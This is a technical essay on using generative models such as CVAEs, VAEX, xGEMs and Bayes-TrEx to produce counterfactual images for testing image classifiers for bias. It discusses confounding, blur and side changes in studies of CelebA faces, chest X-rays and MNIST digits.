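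Suppose the concept is heavy makeup and, within each class, 80% of faces with makeup have long hair, compared with 30% of faces without. The CVAE receives a label for makeup but none for hair. To match the data, it must generate long hair on 80% of the faces with makeup and 30% of the others. The two images in a pair share a code, so switching the makeup label must change the hair in at least half of the pairs. If a classifier's output does not depend on makeup but rises by 0.2 for long hair, Dec-CaCE still gives makeup an effect of 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.10. A better generator would not fix this, because it would reproduce the correlation more accurately.

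Leakage causes the opposite error, because switching the label then changes too little of the image and the estimated effect is too small.

Goyal and colleagues state that their method assumes no serious hidden confounding, and they suggest two checks. Switching the class label should have a large effect on the output for that class, and switching a random label unrelated to the images should have almost none. They acknowledge that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. The second check is particularly poor at detecting confounding, because a random label isn't correlated with any features of the images. A stricter check would use a concept that is correlated with others but that the classifier is known to ignore.

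Although the formula needs only real images, a generator lets us estimate effects for individual images. It can also help when some combinations are rare. If only 1% of horizontal bars are green, an average over the few real examples is noisy, while a generator can combine what it has learned about green bars with what it has learned about horizontal ones. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, prove that generated versions of every image can give a less variable estimate for a rare group than the group's own images, provided that the causal model is correct and the generator adds little noise.

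With text, people can make the edits themselves. For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed, such as the quality of the food, which gave 15,089 texts in all. The change in a classifier's output between two versions of a review is the effect for that review. The paper compares seven ways of predicting these effects. The best overall replaced the edited review with another real review that had the same aspect ratings. It did better than both ConExp and TCAV. None of the seven used a VAE, so the result is not evidence against Dec-CaCE, but it suggests that careful matching of real examples should be a standard comparison for any generator.

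### Makeup, beards and earrings

Face generators do make such side changes. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a smile classifier with a generative adversarial network trained on the CelebA faces. They changed one attribute at a time by moving the code in a direction associated with it. Adding or removing makeup often altered the hair as well, and sometimes a beard. They point out that a large change in the classifier's output could therefore be a response to the makeup or to something else the generator changed. To tell which, they proposed asking people what other attributes they saw change.

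In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied in skin tone, hair length and gender, and asked people to rate every image for these and other attributes. They then used a regression to predict the errors of two gender classifiers from all the ratings together, so that the effect of a beard that appeared along with longer hair would not be attributed to the hair. The project needed about 520,000 ratings, which at 1.2 cents each comes to roughly $6,200.

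On real photographs of members of parliament, both classifiers made most of their errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, once the regression accounted for the rated attributes, skin tone had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender all mattered. Balakrishnan and colleagues think the results differed because hair length is correlated with skin tone in the real photographs. Their own method had a similar problem. When it changed a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, and the regression could not account for them because nobody had rated them.

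Another approach is to give the generator information about the related attributes. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) adds a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others. If the graph has an arrow from age to grey hair, making a face older may also turn the hair grey. This change is part of the effect of age, so it isn't an error. Which side changes to allow depends on the question and on whether the graph is right. In tests on coloured digits with known graphs in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), a generator that followed the correct graph was never significantly worse than the alternatives, but reversing the graph's arrows made it perform worse.

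Newer generators still have this problem. When the method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) edited CelebA faces to look male, it also removed makeup, because makeup and gender are correlated in the data. An older method that forced the requested change pasted facial hair onto women's faces and left visible artefacts. A tester may therefore have to choose between a realistic image with unrequested changes and one with fewer such changes that looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

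Diffusion models often use guidance, which exaggerates the influence of their conditions so that the requested change is clearly visible. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that this can make side changes worse, because it also exaggerates the conditions that were supposed to stay fixed. They measured how well a separate classifier recognised each attribute, using AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, AUROC for the other attributes rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and by 9.0 points with an earlier hierarchical VAE. Exaggerating only the requested attribute reduced this rise to 0.6 points, while AUROC for sex rose by 7.6. These rises are relative to a diffusion model without exaggeration, which may itself make some side changes,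 so a value near zero means only that guidance added almost none.

### Blur as part of the measured effect

Another problem with EncDec-CaCE is that it compares a generated image with a real one. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.90 for a photograph with a car and 0.70 for the CVAE's version without the car. The apparent effect of the car is 0.20. But if the classifier outputs 0.72 when the CVAE encodes and decodes the photograph with the car still present, then 0.18 of that effect comes from the redrawing, probably from blur, and only 0.02 from the car.

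Averaging over many images removes some of this error. For images that contain the concept, the estimator subtracts the generated image's output from the original's, and for the rest it does the reverse. If redrawing shifts every output by the same amount b, and a share p of the images contain the concept, the error in the average is (1 − 2p)b, which is zero when half the images contain the concept. In the bars experiment with 99% and 50% red, p is about 0.75, so the shift would not fully cancel. But b would have to be about 0.7 to explain an estimate of 0.041 when the true effect was 0.395. An average output near 0.5 cannot rise that far, so the cause must be an uneven shift, incomplete recolouring of the bars, or both.

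Dash and colleagues avoid most of this error by comparing the altered image with a reconstruction of the original. Both images come from the same code and the same decoder, so any blur they share affects the classifier's output similarly for each. They tested a classifier that labels CelebA faces as attractive or not in this way. Giving faces brown hair and pale skin changed the label for 18.6% of them, and 94% of those changes were towards "attractive". Brightening the image changed the label slightly more often, for 19.2% of faces, but almost equally in both directions. Their bias score is the share of all faces whose label changed to "attractive" minus the share whose label changed the other way. It was 0.164 for brown hair with pale skin and −0.001 for brightness. Brown hair alone scored 0.041, which suggests that skin colour was the main influence.

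People judged the altered faces to be as realistic as the reconstructions, but this does not show that only the hair and skin had changed. If people with pale skin in CelebA wear more makeup, for instance, makeup could account for part of the 0.164, and the comparison with a reconstruction would not remove its effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues apply the idea to classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. For each patient, they generate 16 versions of the X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages, and average the classifier's output over them. To test whether this reveals bias, they train some classifiers after removing up to 95% of the men with the disease and of the women without it from the training data. The usual loss on real X-rays did not reveal the bias, as it was 0.443 for the most biased classifier and 0.444 for an ordinary one. After averaging over the generated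 versions, the losses were 0.614 and 0.501, respectively.

They also report how often the diagnosis for a generated version differs from the diagnosis for the original X-ray. On images from a different hospital data set, this rate was 15.8% for the most sex-biased classifier and nearly as high, 14.3%, for the ordinary one. The ordinary classifier may have learned to use sex or age on its own, or the generator may alter every X-ray in ways that affect the diagnosis. Using a version generated with the patient's actual sex and age as the baseline, instead of the original X-ray, would help distinguish these explanations.

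## Conditioning a generator on the classifier's own output: VAEX, 2021

To estimate a causal concept effect, a tester has to name the concept beforehand and have labels for it, so the method does not help find a feature nobody suspects. An alternative is to condition the generator on the classifier's own output, request an image that should receive a different output, and look at what has changed. *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals* (Vercheval and Pižurica, 2021) does this for photographs of faces with a model called VAEX.

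### What the new condition teaches the generator

A CVAE that receives true labels learns p(x|y), the distribution of images x in class y. If it receives the classifier's output probabilities instead, it learns p(x|f(x) = ξ), where f(x) is the classifier's output on image x and ξ is the requested list of probabilities. Since the image determines f(x), this is the distribution of real images restricted to those on which the classifier outputs ξ.

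Suppose that cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass, and that a classifier outputs "cow" whenever there is grass. A generator conditioned on true labels would draw cows on grass, but one conditioned on the classifier's outputs would draw green fields, many without cows, which would reveal the fault. If the classifier had instead learned to recognise the animal, both generators would draw cows on grass. The grass would come from the data, but a tester could easily conclude that the classifier relies on it.

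The more accurate the classifier, the less conditioning on its output differs from conditioning on the true labels. Vercheval and Pižurica examined a classifier that sorted CelebA faces by sex with 98.5% accuracy. Replacing the true labels with its predicted labels would move only about 1.5% of the faces to the other group. Anything else the generator learns about this classifier has to come from differences in its predicted probabilities, such as 0.90 versus 0.99.

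Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which left few gradations to learn from. Vercheval and Pižurica therefore spread them out by applying the function

g(p) = ½(√p − √(1 − p) + 1)

twice. This turns 0.99 into 0.87 and 0.999 into 0.93, and leaves 0.5 where it was.

### How VAEX alters a face

VAEX is a hierarchical VAE, so its code has several layers. The first layer gives a coarse description of the image. The decoder uses it to predict a mean and standard deviation for the second layer, and so on down to the finest details. To encode a photograph, the encoder computes a correction from it for each layer and adds this to the decoder's prediction. The layers let the model produce sharper images than a single short code would.

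Before training, VAEX runs the classifier once on every image and stores the resulting probabilities. The encoder and decoder then receive each image's probability as an extra channel with the same value at every pixel, and the probability also shifts the prior mean of the first layer. Training needs no labels, although the classifier itself was trained on labeled images. It also doesn't query the classifier again, which helps if the classifier is slow.

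To alter a face, one encodes it, sets the probability of the other sex to 1, and decodes. This takes one pass through the encoder and decoder, whereas finding a counterfactual by optimization requires adjusting the code many times for each image.

When VAEX was used in this simple way, the classifier assigned only 13.9% of the altered faces to the requested sex. The finer layers described the original face so closely that changing the condition had little effect, much as the face editor of Creswell and colleagues left smiles in place. Vercheval and Pižurica therefore weakened the encoder's corrections with a parameter r. The first layer keeps its correction in full, the second keeps a fraction r, the third r², and so on. (The printed formula applies this factor to the decoder's prediction instead, which does not fit the paper's description.) At r = 1 the image keeps all the photograph's detail,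 while at r = 0 only the first layer comes from the photograph and the decoder generates the rest.

| r | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered faces classified as the requested sex | 13.9% | 71.4% | 96.1% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Image quality was worse for faces altered at r = 0, with an FID of 66.0 compared with 48.1 for plain reconstructions. More importantly for a test, any details that no longer come from the photograph are ones the decoder has learned are typical for the request. The generator contributes most at the settings that change the classifier's output most reliably.

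### Does the classifier expect women to smile?

Vercheval and Pižurica remark that some of the altered faces reveal a bias in the classifier, which associates smiling with women. The method is meant to find such biases, but the images alone don't support this conclusion. If women smile more often than men in CelebA, the smiles may come from the data rather than the classifier.

The paper does not report two controls that would help. One is to train the same model on the true sex labels. If it adds smiles just as often, the data are enough to explain the smiles. The other is to alter only the smile in a set of photographs and see whether the classifier's output for "woman" rises.

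Vercheval and Pižurica also built a variant of VAEX that passes information between the layers in a more conventional way. At r = 0.8, the variant succeeded on 54.4% of faces, compared with 71.4% for VAEX. Yet they found hardly any visible difference between the two models' images, even where the classifier's probabilities were far apart. They conclude that VAEX is more sensitive to the features the classifier uses. If so, a person auditing the classifier by looking at the images would miss some of those features.

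### Reconstructing a photograph from 1,000 scores

With two classes, the output probabilities amount to a single number, so VAEX has to get nearly everything else about a face from its code. The output of a classifier with many classes carries much more information. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to reconstruct photographs from the logits alone, which are the raw scores that a classifier computes before it normalizes them into probabilities. An ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 logits for each image, one per class.

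The generator is part of a generative adversarial network rather than a VAE. It takes 120 random numbers and the classifier's logits for a photograph, and returns a 64-by-64-pixel image. The network it trains against scores images on how real they look and how well they fit the logits.

The reconstructions usually preserved colour, texture and the general background. They often lost the number and exact positions of objects, and whether the scene faced left or right. Image classifiers are commonly trained on mirrored and shifted copies of the same photograph, which would teach them to ignore these differences.

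The generator never receives the photograph, so if a reconstruction matches the original more closely than another picture of the same class would, the extra information must have come through the logits. A detail is not evidence of this just because it looks plausible. In one case the generator turned a red T-shirt into a purple one with a different design. Without the original, a viewer might have concluded that the classifier had detected a purple shirt.

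Teterwak and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a robust one of the same architecture. A robust classifier is trained on images slightly altered to cause errors, which makes it harder to fool. Four people judged 64 pairs of reconstructions and chose the robust classifier's as closer to the original 76.5% of the time. Its reconstructions also changed less when the random numbers changed. This suggests that the robust classifier's logits retain more information about the individual photograph.

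It could also be that they retain the information in a form that is easier for a generator to use. When people compared images from the new generator and an earlier one, both given the same robust classifier's logits, they preferred the new generator's images 87.5% of the time. The earlier generator must have missed details that were in the logits, so a blurry reconstruction does not prove that the classifier has discarded the detail.

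### Information that is present but unused

Even a faithful reconstruction shows only that the logits contain a detail, not that the classifier uses it to choose a class. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 5, 4 and 3. But when Teterwak and colleagues added a constant to the robust classifier's logits in another experiment, the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructed image changed. Brightening a photograph also shifted its logits systematically. Some information about the image's appearance is therefore stored in a shift shared by all the logits, which cannot affect the predicted class.

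*What do your logits know?* (2026) predicts features of the scene directly from the logits, without a generator. The top two logits contained little information about anything except the target object, but a larger selection often predicted the number or colour of background objects better than chance. Predicting directly from the logits rules out the possibility that a decoder added this detail. It doesn't show whether the background affects the model's answer, which can only be tested by changing the background.

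### Feeding the image back to the classifier

An obvious way to check a generated image is to run the classifier on it. If the output differs from the one requested, the image is not an example of what produces the requested output. *FeatInv* (2025) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct images from a classifier's internal feature maps, and treats the classifier's own output as the most reliable measure of success.

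Teterwak and colleagues applied this check to 500 photographs from 50 classes. When the robust classifier had labelled the original correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same class 54% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary classifier. When the classifiers had mislabelled the original, the rates were 35% and 29.9%. All four rates are far above chance for 1,000 classes, but even when the original had been labelled correctly, about half of the reconstructions had lost something the classifier needed. The difference of about five points between the classifiers is small for a sample of this size.

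Newer generators do better on some features. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct faces from 40 logits, each for one attribute. Eyeglasses, hats and neckties were correct more than 97% of the time, while high cheekbones and arched eyebrows were wrong more often. But 40 logits can determine only a tiny part of a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, which contains 196,608 numbers. The diffusion model fills in the rest from what it has learned about faces.

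Very different images can have the same output, so passing the check leaves much of an image's content undetermined. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) demonstrates this with a classifier that can be run exactly in reverse. The network turns an image into its logits and a second set of numbers that don't affect the classification. Combining one image's logits with another image's second set of numbers and running the network in reverse produces an image with exactly the first image's logits, even though much of its content is different.

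In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to change an image of an ordinary 9 so that a classifier would call it a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, one looked like an image designed to fool the classifier, and the third, made with a VAE, looked much more like a 7. The classifier labelled all three as 7s with high confidence. They argue that the VAE's version is more plausible because the VAE has learned what a 7 looks like, and that the classifier may not have.

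They also tried to measure how well such images fit what the classifier has learned. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the logit of the target class, with some added randomness. They then measured the distance between each method's images and the resulting images, with a lower score meaning more faithful. The VAE method scored 0.248 and direct changes to the pixels scored 0.247. The VAE's images were closer to real 7s (0.301 against 0.344 on a similar distance), so the VAE improved realism without improving faithfulness.

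I would not rely heavily on the faithfulness scores, however.

They depend on the raw logit, which includes the shared shift that doesn't affect the probabilities. Two classifiers that make identical predictions on every image could therefore receive different scores.

A second classifier can provide a more practical check. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on the predicted labels of a galaxy classifier that was about 81% accurate, and used it to change photographs from one type of galaxy to another. The classifier classified 98% of the altered images as the requested type, but a stronger classifier, about 85% accurate, did so for only 47%. Some of the difference may come from errors specific to the weaker classifier, which a tester would want to find. The rest may come from images that no astronomer would assign to the requested type, or from mistakes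 by the stronger classifier. People would have to look at the images to separate these cases.

Cao and colleagues then pushed the images further towards the requested type, which raised the stronger classifier's acceptance rate to 82%. The weaker classifier accepted 96%. These images are better pictures of the requested galaxies, and adding them to the weaker classifier's training data improved it slightly. But they lie further from the point at which that classifier's decision changes, so they are less useful for locating that point.

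### Training the classifier and the generator together

VAEX leaves the classifier unchanged. *VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a classifier and a CVAE together, with some shared layers. The CVAE receives the classifier's probabilities as its condition. To produce a counterfactual, VCNet encodes the input and swaps the two highest probabilities, so that 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With only two classes, it sets the other class's probability to 1.

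Guyomard and colleagues tested VCNet mainly on tables of data, such as records of loan applicants or students. They also trained a version in which the classifier came first and the CVAE was added afterwards. The percentages below are the shares of counterfactuals that changed the classifier's prediction:

| Data set | Records | Trained together | CVAE added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | 32,593 | 100% | 74% |
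| Adult | 32,561 | 100% | 84% |
| HELOC | 10,459 | 100% | 77% |
| Titanic | 891 | 92% | 38% |
| Student | 649 | 96% | 46% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 100% | 59% |

On MNIST, joint training gave 99%. But only the last column is relevant for testing an existing classifier, because joint training produces a different classifier, which may rely on different features even if it is equally accurate. The last column is lowest for the three small data sets, so a shortage of examples may be part of the problem.

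Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, go further and build the classifier out of the CVAE. Each class has its own Gaussian prior, whose mean serves as a prototype of the class. To classify an image, the model encodes it and uses Bayes' rule to work out which prior the code probably came from. If all the priors have the same covariance matrix Σ, the log-odds between two classes are a linear function of the code:

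f(z) = w·z + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

A formula then gives the nearest code with any desired log-odds δ:

z′ = z + w(δ − f(z))/(w·w)

For example, let the code be a single number, with prototypes at 1 and −1, a variance of 0.5 and equally common classes. Then w is 4 and b is 0. A code of 0.5 has log-odds of 2, which is an 88% probability of the first class. To request a probability of 25%, we set δ to ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10, which gives a code of −0.27.

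This is exact in code space, but when the new code is decoded into an image and the model encodes that image again, it may not recover the same code. Haselhoff and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for such differences. They then requested probabilities from 5% to 95% and compared them with the ones obtained. With the version of the formula that measures distance relative to the prior's spread, the root-mean-square error was about 9 percentage points for 0s and 1s from MNIST, and about 19 for smiles in CelebA. Moving the code directly towards the other class's prototype reduced the error for smiles to about 14 points but made the images less realistic, raising the FID from 86 to 129.

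The decoded prototypes for smiling looked female, which Haselhoff and colleagues take as a sign of bias. These images are more closely connected to the decision than those in VAEX, because the classifier uses the prototypes. But w depends only on the difference between the two prototypes, so the female appearance cancels out if the prototype for "not smiling" looks equally female. Haselhoff and colleagues also report that the classifier was right on 91.1% of women and 89.9% of men. That gap is weak evidence of bias because it is smaller than the variation in the men's figure between training runs.

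### Counterfactuals that survive a new classifier

A generator conditioned on one classifier's outputs needs retraining when the classifier changes. Cao and colleagues reduce this work by training an ordinary image generator once and adding a smaller network that learns from the predicted labels. For handwritten digits, the smaller network took about 80 seconds to train.

*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to generate counterfactuals meant to remain valid after such a change. Its model, L-GMVAE, learns from predicted labels and gives each class several Gaussian clusters instead of one. To change an input, the method moves its code in a straight line towards the centre of a cluster in the requested class and decodes points along the way. It needs only the classifier's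 predictions, so it works with random forests as well as neural networks.

Two classifiers were tested on each of four tabular datasets, and they assigned every decoded cluster centre to the intended class. These assignments did not change when Jiang and colleagues retrained the classifier 20 times on different selections of the data. For digits, they show only example paths from a 5 to a 7 and do not measure how a classifier responds to them.

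They also tested how much of the original classifier's behaviour the generated data preserved. They trained new random forests on real or generated records labelled with that classifier's predictions, then measured how often the new forests agreed with it. On the Adult data, with a random forest as the original classifier, agreement was 93.8% after training on real records and 81.1% after training on generated ones. On the two data sets with only numerical features, using generated records lowered agreement by about 3 percentage points or less.

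This stability is useful to a loan applicant, who wants advice that will still hold next month, but less useful for testing one particular classifier. If 20 retrained classifiers all accept the same example, it reveals little about what distinguishes any one of them. The cluster centres are also the same for every input in a given class, so they cannot show what mattered for an individual case. Points nearer the original input, where the prediction first changes, are more specific to the classifier, and in Jiang and colleagues' tests, retrained classifiers were also less likely to accept them.

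*AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) continues the work on stability by training a generator against a distribution of plausible classifiers instead of a single one. The generator produces a counterfactual in one pass, and its counterfactuals remain highly valid when the classifier changes. A tester who wants to find the peculiarities of one classifier would instead need images on which that classifier and its plausible alternatives disagree.

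## Searching a generator for images that receive a chosen prediction: xGEMs and Bayes-TrEx

One can train an ordinary generator once, without labels or a classifier, and then search its latent codes for images that a given classifier responds to in a chosen way. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) starts from a real photograph and changes its code until the classifier's prediction changes. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) instead draws many unrelated images to which the classifier assigns roughly the same chosen probability. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) similarly searches a VAE's codes for plausible test inputs.

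In the tests with a CVAE, the tester chose the label and hoped the image depicted it. Here the generator has no label input. The search keeps an image only if the classifier gives the chosen answer, so the tester knows the predicted label in advance but not which class the image depicts. A program can't find the classifier's errors by comparing labels, so someone has to look at the images.

### From a photograph to the decision boundary

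Let x₀ be a real image, G the decoder, f the classifier and t the class that f should predict. The xGEM, short for "manifold guided exemplar", is the image G(z) whose code z minimizes

d(x₀, G(z)) + λ ℓ(f(G(z)), t)

Here d measures how much the generated image differs from the original, and ℓ is the classifier's loss for class t, which is large when the classifier thinks t unlikely. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The search goes as follows:

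1. Encode x₀ to get a starting code z.
2. Decode z, run the classifier, and calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to z.
3. Move z a small distance against the gradient.
4. Repeat until the classifier predicts t, and keep the image at which it first does so.

(The printed algorithm adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss and must be a slip.)

Suppose the code is a single number z, the photograph's code is −1, the distance is (z + 1)², and the classifier's log-odds for the target class are 2z, so its decision changes at z = 0. With λ = 4 and a step size of 0.1, the first step moves z from −1 to −0.30 and the second moves it to 0.08, where the classifier gives the target class a probability of 54%. With λ below 2, the search would settle before reaching 0, because the pull of the distance term toward −1 would be stronger there than the opposing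 pull of the classifier's loss.

The second step needs the classifier's gradients, so the method doesn't work with a classifier that returns only its predictions, even though Joshi and colleagues call the classifier a black box. The objective has no term for the prior, so only the distance from the photograph keeps the code out of regions where the decoder has had little training.

The intermediate images in a search can be informative, as well as the final one. In one MNIST example, the search changed a 5 into a 7, and the classifier's prediction went from 5 to 8 and then to 7. The images it classified as 8 already looked like 7s to Joshi and colleagues. If other people agree, the search happened to find a classifier error, although a single path through a VAE's images can't show how common such errors are.

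### Hair colour and gender

The main experiment tests whether the method can expose a classifier that relies on gender. Joshi and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish black hair from blond in CelebA faces. The ordinary one learned from all faces with either hair colour. The skewed one learned only from black-haired men and blond women, so it could do well in training by recognising gender instead of hair colour. On the same validation faces, the ordinary classifier classified 99.3% correctly and the skewed one 91.6%.

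They then altered each face until the predicted hair colour changed, and used a separate gender classifier to see whether the predicted gender had changed too. It changed for 17% of faces with the ordinary hair classifier and 43% with the skewed one:

| Original face | Ordinary classifier | Skewed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
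| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All faces | 17.0% | 43.2% |

This is better evidence about a classifier than the smiling faces from VAEX, because it includes a comparison. Both columns used the same photographs, VAE and gender classifier, so the difference must come from the hair classifiers. The rate rose sharply only for black-haired men turned blond and blond women turned black-haired, the two cases where the skewed training data link the new hair colour to the other gender. If the skewed classifier had simply required longer searches, and these had damaged faces at random, the rate should have risen in every group.

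The ordinary classifier's 45.5% for black-haired men is harder to interpret. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) present the same experiment again in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* and note that most blond people in the standard training set are labelled female. Judging by the group results, about 94% of the blond faces in the test were women. The ordinary classifier may have learned some of this association. But the VAE was trained on the same faces and may have few codes that decode to a blond man. The search could then turn a man into a woman because the VAE has no easier way to produce blond hair, even if the classifier uses only the hair.

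A third hair classifier, trained on equal numbers of men and women for each hair colour, would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Without it, the study shows that one classifier relies on gender more than the other, but not how much the ordinary classifier relies on it.

A figure caption in the first paper and the appendix of the second swap the two classifiers. The accuracies support the version given here, because a classifier trained without any black-haired women or blond men should do worse on validation faces that include them.

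### The gender classifier and the redrawn face

All these percentages depend on the gender classifier's judgments. Joshi and colleagues wanted it to be equally reliable for both hair colours. At first, one of its two error rates was 0.2% for black-haired faces and 1.8% for blond ones. They adjusted the classifier so that the rate for black-haired faces rose to 1.8% too.

The gender classifier may still use hair colour even though its error rates on photographs are equal. On a clear photograph, it may have enough other evidence to be right whatever the hair colour. On a blurry VAE image, blond hair might lead it to predict "female" even though the face has not changed. This could account for part of the 45.5%. It is less likely to explain the rise with the skewed classifier, because Joshi and colleagues observed that searches with that classifier changed the background more than the hair.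 People looking at a sample of the altered faces could have settled the question. The 2019 paper also acknowledges that automatic gender recognition can harm transgender and non-binary people, which is a more basic objection. CelebA's two gender labels record only how annotators perceived each face.

Like EncDec-CaCE, the measure compares a generated image with the original photograph, so it includes any change in the gender classifier's answer caused by reconstruction alone. Joshi and colleagues show a few plain reconstructions but do not report how often the classifier's answer changed for these images.

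The results for blond men suggest that it sometimes did. With either hair classifier, there was no obvious reason for a search targeting black hair to make a man look female, yet the predicted gender changed for 14% to 15% of these faces. The gender classifier's error rates on real photographs were no higher than 1.8%. A VAE trained on few blond men may reconstruct one as a woman before the search begins. Reconstruction probably matters much less for blond women. Their rate with the ordinary classifier was only 4.8%, including any changes caused by reconstruction, so reconstruction can explain little of the rise to 50.2%.

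*Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a similar experiment in the other direction, in which the classifier under test predicts gender. Searches tended to turn men's hair blond and women's hair black, which suggested that the classifier relied on hair colour. After the classifier was retrained without any blond women, the search in the example of a man's face still eventually produced blond hair, but the classifier's probability for "male" now fell sharply even when the hair was not blond. The blond hair in the second run can't be evidence that the classifier associated it with women, since its training data contained no blond women. Some of it presumably came from the generator. The evidence consists of two example faces, but retraining the classifier while keeping the generator is a good control, and it is easy to do with a search.

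### Sampling codes near a target confidence

An xGEM is a single image close to a chosen photograph. *Bayes-TrEx* addresses the broader question of which images receive a given prediction, such as a 50% probability of being a 4.

Let f(G(z)) be the probability that the classifier gives to one class for the image decoded from z, and let t be the target. We would like codes from the prior for which f(G(z)) equals t. But the chance that a random code hits a target such as 0.5 exactly is normally zero, so the method treats t as a noisy measurement of f(G(z)), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given that measurement is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the measurement:

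p(z|t) ∝ p(z) exp(−(f(G(z)) − t)² / 2σ²)

With a standard Gaussian prior, the logarithm of the right-hand side is, apart from a constant,

−½‖z‖² − (f(G(z)) − t)² / 2σ²

The second term has the same role as the classifier's loss in xGEMs. The first term keeps the code near the centre of the prior, whereas xGEMs keeps the image near a photograph.

*Bayes-TrEx* uses σ = 0.05. An image that misses the target by 0.05 has 61% of the weight of an exact hit, one that misses by 0.10 has 14%, and one that misses by 0.20 has 0.03%. Missing by 0.10 reduces the weight by the same factor as moving one number in the code from 0 to 2. To find an image that is ambiguous between two classes, we can multiply by a closeness factor for each class, so that both probabilities have to be near 0.5.

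Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because f and G are both neural networks. Markov chain Monte Carlo instead takes a long random walk through the codes. In its simplest form, each step proposes a small random change to the current code. If the new code has a higher weight, the walk moves there. If it has, say, a third of the old weight, the walk moves there with probability one third and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its total weight.

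Sampling codes has an advantage over searching for the best one. Byun and colleagues' search for codes that made the classifier uncertain often produced invalid images, whereas a sampler with the prior in its formula returns codes that random generation could plausibly have produced. If the VAE is poor, though, these codes may still decode to smudges, as random codes may.

The samples also don't show how common such images are. If one code in a million gives the requested confidence and the rest give confidences far from it, a successful run will return almost only images from those rare codes. To learn how often a classifier is unsure, we would have to count its unsure answers on ordinary random samples.

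### Ambiguous digits from a VAE but not from a GAN

The method is useful for finding ambiguous images, because real data sets contain so few. In *Bayes-TrEx*, only 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images were ambiguous to the classifier. Ten digits form 45 pairs, so most pairs have no real example in the test set.

With a VAE as the generator, the search found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs. With a generative adversarial network (GAN), it had "only rare successes", even though the GAN was the better generator by the usual measure, with an FID of 12 on MNIST compared with 72 for the VAE (lower is better).

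The sampler may have failed to reach suitable codes in the GAN, or there may have been hardly any to reach because the classifier was confident about nearly everything the GAN generated. To check that the sampler could work with the GAN, the researchers trained a classifier that was always ambiguous and repeated the search with it. This search succeeded, which supports the second explanation.

That control is weaker than it may seem, because if a classifier is ambiguous about every image, every code meets the request and the sampler doesn't need to search. The search is harder when the classifier is certain about almost all images and unsure about a few. Where it gives nearly the same confident answer for all neighbouring codes, the closeness term is flat and does not guide the walk towards the exceptions. A harder test would use a classifier trained to be unsure about a small, known group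 of digits, such as 7s with a crossbar.

If the GAN reproduced the real data perfectly, about 12 in 10,000 of its images would be ambiguous, or roughly one in 37,500 for each of the 45 pairs if they were spread evenly. A run of 2,000 steps could easily miss an image that rare unless the surrounding codes helped steer the sampler towards it. Rare successes are therefore roughly what one would expect from an accurate generator with an ordinary sampler, and they don't imply that the GAN can't draw an ambiguous digit.

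A tester needs to know why the classifier was uncertain about the VAE's images, and there are at least two possible reasons. A code that lies between the 4s and the 9s may decode to a shape between a 4 and a 9, in which case the uncertainty is appropriate and a person would share it. Or the digit may be recognisable but have soft grey edges, which are unusual in MNIST, and the classifier may be uncertain because of them. In the second case, a tester could mistake an effect of the VAE's blur for the boundary between 4 and 9.

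The comparison between generators does not separate these two causes, because the VAE and the GAN differ both in sharpness and in how they treat the gaps between classes. A VAE spreads its probability too widely, so it fills the gaps with intermediate shapes. A GAN's training penalizes images that the discriminator can recognise as fake, which discourages such shapes. Blur and blending therefore occur together in the VAE and are both rare in the GAN. The finding does show that a classifier's uncertainty about VAE images does not reliably indicate its uncertainty about realistic ones.

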